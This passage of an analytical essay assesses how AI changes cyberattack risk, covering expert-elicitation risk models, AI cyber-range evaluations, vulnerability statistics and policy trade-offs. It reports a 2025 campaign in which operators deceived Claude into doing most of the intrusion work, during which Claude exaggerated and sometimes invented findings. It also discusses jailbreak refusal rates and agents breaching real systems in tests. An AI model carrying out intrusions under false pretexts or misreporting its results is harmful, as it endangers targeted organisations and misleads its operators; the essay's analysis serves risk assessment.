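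The best AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. It made the most difference to phishing by hobbyists, because it could write personalised emails and collect and process information about the targets. It made less difference to attacks on large infrastructure, because it could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. AI was expected to do so once it could complete the hardest tasks in the two tests. AI also seemed to give ransomware teams much more help against small companies than against large ones, so there was no clear sign that it let them move up to bigger targets.

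Expected damage fell in the other two models, which covered spying by top states and ransomware against large companies. The explanation given was that AI tools would slow down or mislead attackers who already had good methods. That is plausible for an elite spy agency, though such an agency could stop using a tool that did not work.

Part of the fall, however, comes from how Murray and colleagues made the estimates. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight by playing five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. These simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which can lower an average on its own. Suppose nine companies pay a ransom of $1 million and a tenth pays $21 million, for an average of $3 million. A simulated expert who predicts that every company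 will pay about $1.2 million with AI has raised the typical ransom but cut the average by 60%.

Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with the human ones in the model of ransomware against small companies. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates for numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that an AI able to do harder tasks would help attackers less, which makes no sense because it can also do all the easier tasks.

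The human panelists made mistakes too. One predicted a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. But if the human panel's estimates are more accurate, the results for the other eight models are probably too low.

### From test tasks to real attacks

The weakest step in SaferAI's method is going from a test score to a real attack. Murray and colleagues use Cybench and BountyBench to predict how much AI will help with phishing, where they find the largest effect, but neither benchmark involves deceiving anyone. The simulated experts gave reasons unrelated to solving security puzzles. They seem to have treated the scores as a sign of the AI's general capability and then drawn on what they knew about chatbots.

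Murray and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that no suitable tests of deception existed, that they assume the scores give some indication of other abilities, and that they want to fill the gap. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it means the phishing result depends more on informed opinion than on test scores.

The two tests are more relevant to breaking into computers, though they still leave out much of what makes real attacks hard, such as staying unnoticed for weeks. The best AI in the study could do 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. AI became much better at writing exploits in 2026, so the study's results for an AI that can do the hardest tasks are probably now a better guide than its results for "current" AI.

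Halstead and Righetti avoid much of this problem by starting from what people can do with AI rather than what AI can do alone. If a study showed that a quarter of lone professionals could write elite exploits with AI, few people would doubt that it mattered. But nobody seems to have run such a study, so nobody knows whether the world has reached the starting point of GovAI's model. SaferAI's models start from scores that companies publish all the time, but they need a great deal of guesswork to turn those scores into estimates of damage, more than GovAI's model needs after its starting point.

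### False precision

A figure such as 41% looks like a measurement. Halstead and Righetti accept that numbers can make people overconfident, especially when the data are poor and the experts disagree. But they argue that the main alternative, intuition, is also open to bias and is harder to criticise, and that even a rough estimate can guide a decision if it comes with a wide range. Murray and colleagues are more cautious about their own results and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They published the figures so that other experts could find exactly where they disagree.

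The worm survey shows that this can work. Without numbers, everyone involved might have agreed that a criminal team "could" release a worm, and nobody would have noticed that some meant 4% and others 90%. Researchers now know that the motives of such teams deserve more study. The numbers are less useful to a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The top of each 90% range in the worm model is ten to a hundred times the bottom, so a range could easily include both acceptable and unacceptable risks.

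Splitting a risk into small parts also may not make the total more accurate. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they help ensure that all the experts picture the same attack. But experts might agree on every part and still reject the product, because they think the parts affect each other or that something is missing. Multiplying their answers then hides the disagreement. SaferAI's models have no check for this, whereas Halstead and Righetti also ask for the total, and they noticed the implausible $10 billion and $15 billion by comparing several methods.

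### Defenders who react and attacks that pay

Both calculations hold defences fixed while AI improves, although defenders can use AI too. Halstead and Righetti leave the benefits to defenders out of their formula but discuss them separately. They expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, because it speeds up writing both exploits and fixes but does less to get people to install the fixes. For widely used software, they guess that 90% of users install a fix within two weeks to three months, and the extra risk is concentrated in that period. After six to twelve months, defenders start to benefit from new software that developers checked with AI before it shipped. The estimate of an added $1 billion to $10 billion a year therefore fits the first few months after a release better than the years that follow.

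They also count only the first major worm. That worm might scare people into improving their security, as the worms of the early 2000s did, so a second might do less damage. A second might also come sooner because other people copied the idea. Halstead and Righetti say these effects are too hard to model. Leaving them out is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, since it wants to prevent the first attack, but it means the estimate doesn't cover the total damage from worms.

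Murray and colleagues say their models will need constant updating because criminals, victims and the police keep adapting. They give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was once known for both stealing and encrypting data but increasingly only steals it. A model that treated encryption as a necessary step would count some of Cl0p's profitable attacks as failures.

The terms in the formula also affect each other, and updating the figures does not solve this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ransomware attempt costs a gang $20,000 and has a 5% chance of earning $300,000. An attempt earns $15,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so gangs have little reason to try. If AI raises the chance to 8%, an attempt earns $24,000 on average. The formula gives a 1.6-fold increase in damage, but attacks are now profitable, so the number of gangs could grow many times over.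 Growth would later slow as gangs ran out of easy victims and the remaining companies spent more on security.

Murray and colleagues recognise that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. An expert can allow for this when estimating the number of teams, but the calculation doesn't require that estimate to be consistent with the one for profits. This may be partly why their experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about the chances of success, and why the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

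The problem is less serious for worms, because they have been a poor way to make money. WannaCry's ransom accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted attack. A worm also attracts attention from every government whose computers it reaches. The people most likely to release one probably want destruction or notoriety, and higher profits would not increase their number.

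## What attackers and AI systems have done in cybersecurity

The worm and ransomware models both rely on experts' guesses about how attackers would use AI. Some direct evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what people ask their models to do, and from security companies, which record which software flaws attackers use. Tests show what the models could do for someone with unrestricted access. Test results improved greatly in 2026, while known attacks changed much less.

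### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

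The human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, from exploring a target's network to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators' remaining work was mostly deciding whether to go on to the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

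The group wrote very little hacking software of its own. It relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, and its own programming mostly connected them to Claude. A state-sponsored group could presumably have used the same tools without AI, so it seems the group already had access to known means of attack, and AI let it do more with fewer people.

Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because well-resourced professionals ran it. It can't be used to measure uplift either, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have attacked without Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

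### Sorting attacks into known techniques

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a much larger group of attackers, drawn from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that SaferAI used to split its ransomware attack into steps. The actions covered 482 of the catalogue's techniques and all 14 of its broad categories, called tactics.

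Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare. About 69% had it help develop their tools, mostly malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much harm the person did or could have done. By contrast, formulas for cyber risk usually multiply their terms, so a zero in any term makes the result zero. As an invented example, suppose each part is worth up to 10 points, and a hobbyist who builds a dangerous tool by accident gets 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 9 for possible harm. The hobbyist's score is 18 out of 30 if the parts are added, but 0 if they are multiplied.

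multiplied: 0 × 9 × 9 = 0

added: 0 + 9 + 9 = 18 out of 30

Adding the parts of the score makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, because the total can still flag an account when one part is missing or unclear. But the total is neither a probability nor an amount of damage, so it can't be used to calculate expected damage. An account that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30.

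The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. The increase is therefore reasonable evidence that the attackers Anthropic caught were giving Claude riskier work, but weaker evidence that cyberattacks in general became more dangerous.

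All 13,873 actions fitted the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that attackers did nothing new with AI, because the method could hardly have produced any other result. If an action had no exact entry, the researchers would probably have put it under the nearest one or left it out. The catalogue also lists only single steps, so it cannot record new ways of combining them.

The 2025 espionage group, for example, received the maximum score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because an AI chose and carried out one step after another with little human direction, and ATT&CK has no entry for that. Guru and colleagues want new categories for such behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue. New categories would help investigators record how much an AI did by itself. The campaign was still not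 a novel threat, because teams of human hackers already carry out the same steps in sequence.

### Claude Mythos and Astra

The attackers in that analysis used generally available models. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic unveiled a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access to only a limited number of security researchers. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a government summary, reports that Anthropic says Mythos can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits by itself. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws.

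The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

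Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference. It matters more that a second company's model succeeded at all. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A company that withheld its model could therefore delay attackers only until another company released a similar one.

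In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which roughly means that it could attack well-protected systems without a person guiding it. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

One of the tests behind that decision was ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The perfect score probably overstated Astra's ability, though the newer flaws may have been harder. Astra still did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days.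 Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found a large improvement over Sol. In one case, Astra found and exploited a flaw in part of a common browser. But the test ran with one of the browser's normal protections switched off, so an attacker would have needed another exploit to get past that protection and take full control of an ordinary browser.

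OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Everyone else got a version that refuses many hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is still high:

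1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This exaggerates the attacker's chances. OpenAI also screens conversations with separate programs and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, so each failed attempt makes the next one harder. A whole attack requires help with many steps, so a single forbidden answer would rarely be enough.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range has stronger security and no such route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five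 hours* (2026).

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public could do with the models.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a network and attacking one are different tasks. AISI does not appear to have timed human experts on Zero Energy.

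Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. But these runs are much weaker evidence about other networks than one run on each of twelve networks would be.

The test was also easier than a real attack in two important ways. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, similar to what an attacker with a foothold would have, although the models still had no passwords. No security team was watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice. Thesis9 adds that the range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

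AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this range required. That is a fair description of their ability, but the result does not give a minimum chance of success against a real company, where the attacker would also have to get in from outside and avoid the defenders. If, to use invented figures, an attacker had a 20% chance of getting a foothold and a 50% chance of escaping notice afterwards, even a model that always succeeded at everything else would complete only 10% of its attacks.

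### An old method at a new price

Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing their own hypotheses and building tools for the task. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before, and it thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The attack plans were new, but breaking into a network this way is still a known threat, just as a worm is when it uses a new zero-day.

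People with fewer resources could now do this. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra would fit within the lowest tier on RAND's scale, which allows one person several days and $1,000. The next tier's limit of $10,000 would pay for about 60 such runs. Real networks might take more work than Zero Energy, but an attacker who fails against one company can try another. The main obstacle for people in these tiers is now getting access to a model this capable without its safeguards.

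The Zero Energy result fits the NCSC's forecasts. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that, for the period to 2027, the NCSC had predicted that AI would improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". The NCSC also thought it highly likely that more states and other groups would gain the ability to break into networks with AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The NCSC nevertheless called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

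### A hundred thousand flaws

The number of publicly recorded software flaws has risen sharply, as would be expected if AI has made them much easier to find. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

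VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws:

2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670

2026, to mid-November: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400

The second figure is only a rough guide. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, when the number of recorded flaws had reached 57,883. Roughly 40,000 more flaws appeared in the next eleven weeks, and attackers have had little time to use those. By design, the scoreboard does not report the ratio of the two counts. More organisations can now issue the official identification numbers for flaws, so part of the growth in recorded flaws comes from more reporting rather than more discoveries.

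The most detailed figures cover the first half of the year. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. But someone had reported these flaws publicly, usually so that the software's makers could fix them. Criminals who find flaws with AI keep them secret, so the 1.3% is very little evidence of what attackers themselves have found.

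A better sign of attackers' own discoveries is the share of exploited flaws that they first exploited on or before the day the flaw became public. That share fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026, but it should have risen if criminals were finding many more zero-days with AI. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, although far more flaws were available. The figures end in June, before Astra's release, and cannot include attacks that nobody has noticed.

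Attackers seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much shorter delay, from the security company Rapid7. The two figures probably cover different flaws or measure from different events, so following one series over time makes more sense than comparing them.

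Official lists can also miss attacks. In November, VulnCheck put decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, on the internet. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of their official registration. As of early December, the US government's list of exploited flaws included none of OpenEMR's. The attacks on the decoys show that the flaws were being exploited, but not that any clinic lost data.

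### When two flaws matter more than thousands

Counting flaws gives each one equal weight, although one may affect a few hundred computers and another most of the internet. The NSA exploit used in both WannaCry and NotPetya would barely change a count of 100,000. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Total damage could therefore rise sharply while the share of flaws exploited stayed at 1.4%.

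Suppose researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, and reported them to its developers. Two more would hardly change the yearly count of flaws, but attackers could use them against a large part of the internet until website owners installed the fixes.

In this invented case, AI helps the defenders first, because the people who find the flaws report them. If a criminal group found them first, the count would still go up by only two, but the outcome would probably be much worse, since attacks could begin before any fix existed.

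### What else attackers need

A flaw is useful to an attacker only if they can reach a vulnerable computer, write a working exploit, stay unnoticed and get something worthwhile at the end. AI's help with writing exploits is still uneven outside the laboratory. VulnCheck's researchers review exploit code published online, and Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI has increased the amount of it. Fake exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and the most common reason the researchers reject a submission is that it contains no exploit code.

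Many attackers also don't need a new flaw, because an easier way in already exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems in tests that summer, and most of these break-ins used basic means such as exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Finding thousands of new flaws would add little to the options of an attacker who already has a valid password, and fixing them would not stop that attacker.

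The work after the break-in is harder to judge from public data. Only 54 of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts used AI to move through a victim's network, but the Astra models did this reliably in AISI's cyber range. Attackers who got similar models could therefore find this step much easier. Their motives would not change, however. A criminal still has to turn access into money, and one who already has more victims than they can blackmail gains little from another.

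According to Martin, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attacking is easier to automate than defending. An attacker's program can detect when an exploit has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. In defense, there may be no clear sign of success for a program to detect, and a mistake could shut down the system it is protecting. Chismon concludes that people still have to approve many defensive actions, which slows defenders down.

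Yet by late September, when software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may have lacked something other than flaws, or safeguards and limited access may have kept the best models from them. The second explanation can be tested fairly soon. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months. Users can easily get around the safeguards on downloadable models. If the gap also holds for Astra's abilities, a downloadable model could match the September version between January and April 2027. If restricted access has been the main obstacle, attacks should start to rise soon afterwards.

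## How overestimates and underestimates distort policy

A threat model helps defenders decide where to put protection. If attackers use known means, defenders know which materials, services and vulnerable systems an attack needs, and can add safeguards there that work whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms, software makers can fix flaws, and banks can hold a suspicious payment until someone phones the customer.

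If AI supplies new means of attack, the same checks may miss them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that DNA companies' screening software often failed to flag the altered sequences. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But the software had looked for resemblance to known threats, and a truly new agent might not resemble any. The AI model could then be the first place where anyone could notice the problem, which strengthens the case for restricting it.

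But novelty defeats some checks more than others. Someone with an entirely new design still has to buy DNA and laboratory supplies, and a seller can check who the customer is without recognising the sequence. A worm that uses a zero-day can get past software that looks for known attacks, but it can't wipe a backup disconnected from the network. A novel weapon therefore strengthens the case for restricting models mainly when no other check could stop it.

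### Defences downstream of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers use its output, because harm often depends on context the model lacks. A phishing gang might use AI to read social media profiles, pick out employees of a large company and write each of them a friendly email. Each task is innocent by itself, and only the gang's own software combines them. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, so a rule strict enough to make the model refuse the fraudster would make it refuse the marketer too, a problem that email filters and secure logins don't have.

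*AI safety is not a model property*, from AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes this from jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model break its own rules. Developers might learn to prevent jailbreaks, but the gang in the example doesn't need one.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also favours managing the downstream effects of misuse, mainly because restrictions on models are easy to avoid. Safeguards are modestly effective on models that companies run themselves, but sophisticated users can switch to downloadable ones.

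The argument from context works best for phishing. It is weaker for requests that few honest people make, such as help making a virus spread more easily. Some honest virologists study this, but a company can ask them to identify themselves, as Anthropic does before giving anyone access to Mythos.

Other writers reply that some harms leave no time for downstream defences. WannaCry spread within hours, and a contagious virus could reach several countries before anyone identified it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Thompson accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, which would justify stopping companies from selling some products.

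Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this. An attacker does not have to wait while companies slowly reorganise around AI, and restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run. But they think such restrictions would help for a few months at most. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, governments would have to control downloadable models and perhaps even what researchers publish.

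Whether a few months is enough depends on the defence. If someone finds the flaws in widely used software and writes the fixes early, most users will probably install them before downloadable models catch up with the leading closed ones. A hospital that has to replace old equipment may need years, and so may a government that wants to produce vaccines faster. A short restriction is therefore much more useful against software attacks than against biological ones, unless governments can extend it.

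Downstream defences also protect no one until they exist. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected them, partly because building them requires many agencies and legislatures to work together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. They warn that a breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo such a restriction overnight and leave an unprepared society exposed. But if a government rejects restrictions and then fails to build downstream defences, society would be just as exposed, even before such a breakthrough.

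### The break-even rule

A measure is worth its cost if it prevents more expected damage than it costs:

cut in probability × loss > cost of the measure

Suppose that a measure costs $50 million and that the attack it guards against would cause a loss of $10 billion.

break-even cut = $50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

The measure is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than that, for example from 2% to 1%. Only the net reduction counts, so if half the attackers it stops find another route to the same harm, only half of the reduction counts.

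A tenfold error in either direction can reverse the decision:

| | True cut | True benefit | Estimated cut | Estimated benefit | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat underestimated | 2 points | $200 million | 0.2 points | $20 million | Reject | Loses a net gain of $150 million |
| Threat overestimated | 0.2 points | $20 million | 2 points | $200 million | Adopt | Wastes $30 million |

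A tenfold error in the loss would have the same effect. The disagreement over who would release a worm showed that errors of this size are easy to make.

The table's case for caution is that an unnecessary measure wastes at most its $50 million cost, while a missed one can lose far more. This holds only if the $50 million includes every loss the measure causes, such as research that never happens and tools that defenders can't use. Those losses are hard to count, and people who want the measure have little reason to look for them.

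For the largest losses, a measure can be worth funding even if the risk estimate is ten times too high. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the loss would be $1 trillion. A $50 million measure would then break even by cutting the yearly chance by 0.005 percentage points, a sixtieth of the total. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the measure would have to remove a sixth of it, which is harder but might still be possible. However, removing the whole 0.3% would be worth only $3 billion a year, so a restriction that cost the economy $20 billion a year would cost more than it saved even if it worked perfectly.

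Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past ones, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also impossible to measure how much benefit a restriction prevents, or the value of freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to setting risks aside for being speculative or not yet immediate.

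Their objection is a good reason to distrust a precise answer, but a government can still use the rule in reverse. If it can't estimate how much DNA screening would reduce the risk, it can work out how large the reduction would need to be and then judge whether that is believable.

The rule also gives Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies some support. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a summary of their book, points out that better laboratory security would guard against accidental leaks as well as AI-aided attacks. Suppose a $50 million measure cuts the chance of an AI-aided attack by 0.2 percentage points and the chance of an equally costly accident by 0.4. The first benefit alone is worth $20 million, so the measure would fail the test, but the two together are worth $60 million. By contrast, a restriction on an AI model usually prevents only harms that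 involve AI.

### Releases that cannot be undone

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a mistaken release can go on causing damage for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and adding $1 billion of damage a year. Extra testing would cost $50 million, including the delay, and would have a 50% chance of revealing the danger in time to prevent the release.

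| Kind of release | Damage continues for | Expected damage | Expected saving from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers | 3 months, until it withdraws the model | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Downloadable | 5 years, until defences catch up | $500 million | $250 million |
| Downloadable, but a rival will release an equivalent in 6 months | 6 extra months | $50 million | $25 million |

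The tests are worth $50 million only in the second case. The first two rows describe the same model with the same chance of being dangerous, and differ only in how long a mistake lasts. The example assumes the damage comes gradually. If the first misuse were a pandemic, withdrawing the model afterwards would help very little, and the first row would be much closer to the second.

The third row is another example of the moving baseline. If a government required both companies to test, testing would cost $100 million and save $250 million, so the rule would be worthwhile for the two together even though it is not for either one separately.

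Restrictions can also be hard to undo. A bad one can last for years, although it can still be repealed. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new dual-use technology would leave governments with more power over what people may build and publish. In the 1990s, the US government controlled the export of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually removed most of those limits, and encryption became essential to online banking.

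### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, unless stopped, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. American and British leaders used this as their main public argument for war and invaded in March 2003, starting a war that killed more than 100,000 people. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found only some old chemical shells. Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles after the 1991 Gulf War and had no active programme to build new weapons.

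The agencies were overcorrecting for an earlier mistake. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than outsiders had believed, and Iraq hid its biological programme from them until 1995. By 2002, analysts therefore treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well, so inspections that found nothing could hardly change their minds.

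Intelligence analysts assessing Iraq's weapons also based one uncertain judgement on another. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mostly from a single defector, who later admitted lying. Suppose a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is about 34%.

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

An analyst who treats each assumption as settled before moving on to the next will be confident in a conclusion that is probably false.

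In December 2002, the US government announced that it would offer the smallpox vaccine to about half a million health workers, partly because officials worried that Iraq might have the virus. Fewer than 40,000 took it. The vaccine has rare but serious side effects, and many health workers doubted that the threat justified the risk.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. Many news reports predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) would disrupt that year's elections. Kapoor and Narayanan had forecast the opposite. They tested their forecast in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* by reviewing all 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected worldwide.

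They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. In California, a candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. For the other 39 cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or an actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case.

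The most famous case was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. If a human impersonator would have charged $200, AI made the recording 200 times cheaper. But the cost of the recording was never the limiting factor, because someone still had to get the call to voters and convince them that the president was phoning them personally. The consultant behind it also faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges. Misleading content made without AI spread with similar success, and one American project found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones.

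The study has some weaknesses. *WIRED* could list only the cases that somebody noticed, the cost estimates are Kapoor and Narayanan's own, and they were checking their own prediction. A count of deepfakes also doesn't measure their effect on votes. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. But the prediction was that a flood of deception would decide elections, and nobody has found evidence that this happened.

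Companies and governments had acted on that prediction. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the American election, including harmless ones. In September 2024, California passed a law against deceptive AI content about elections, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of it for restricting free speech.

Later evidence mostly supports the sceptics. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes online were deceptive, even during elections. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, but she won easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people do use AI for manipulation, but this was not yet widespread. It also found that, in experiments, AI-written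 text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. A chatbot that argues with millions of voters individually would work differently from a fake video, so the failed forecast about deepfakes is weak evidence about that risk.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

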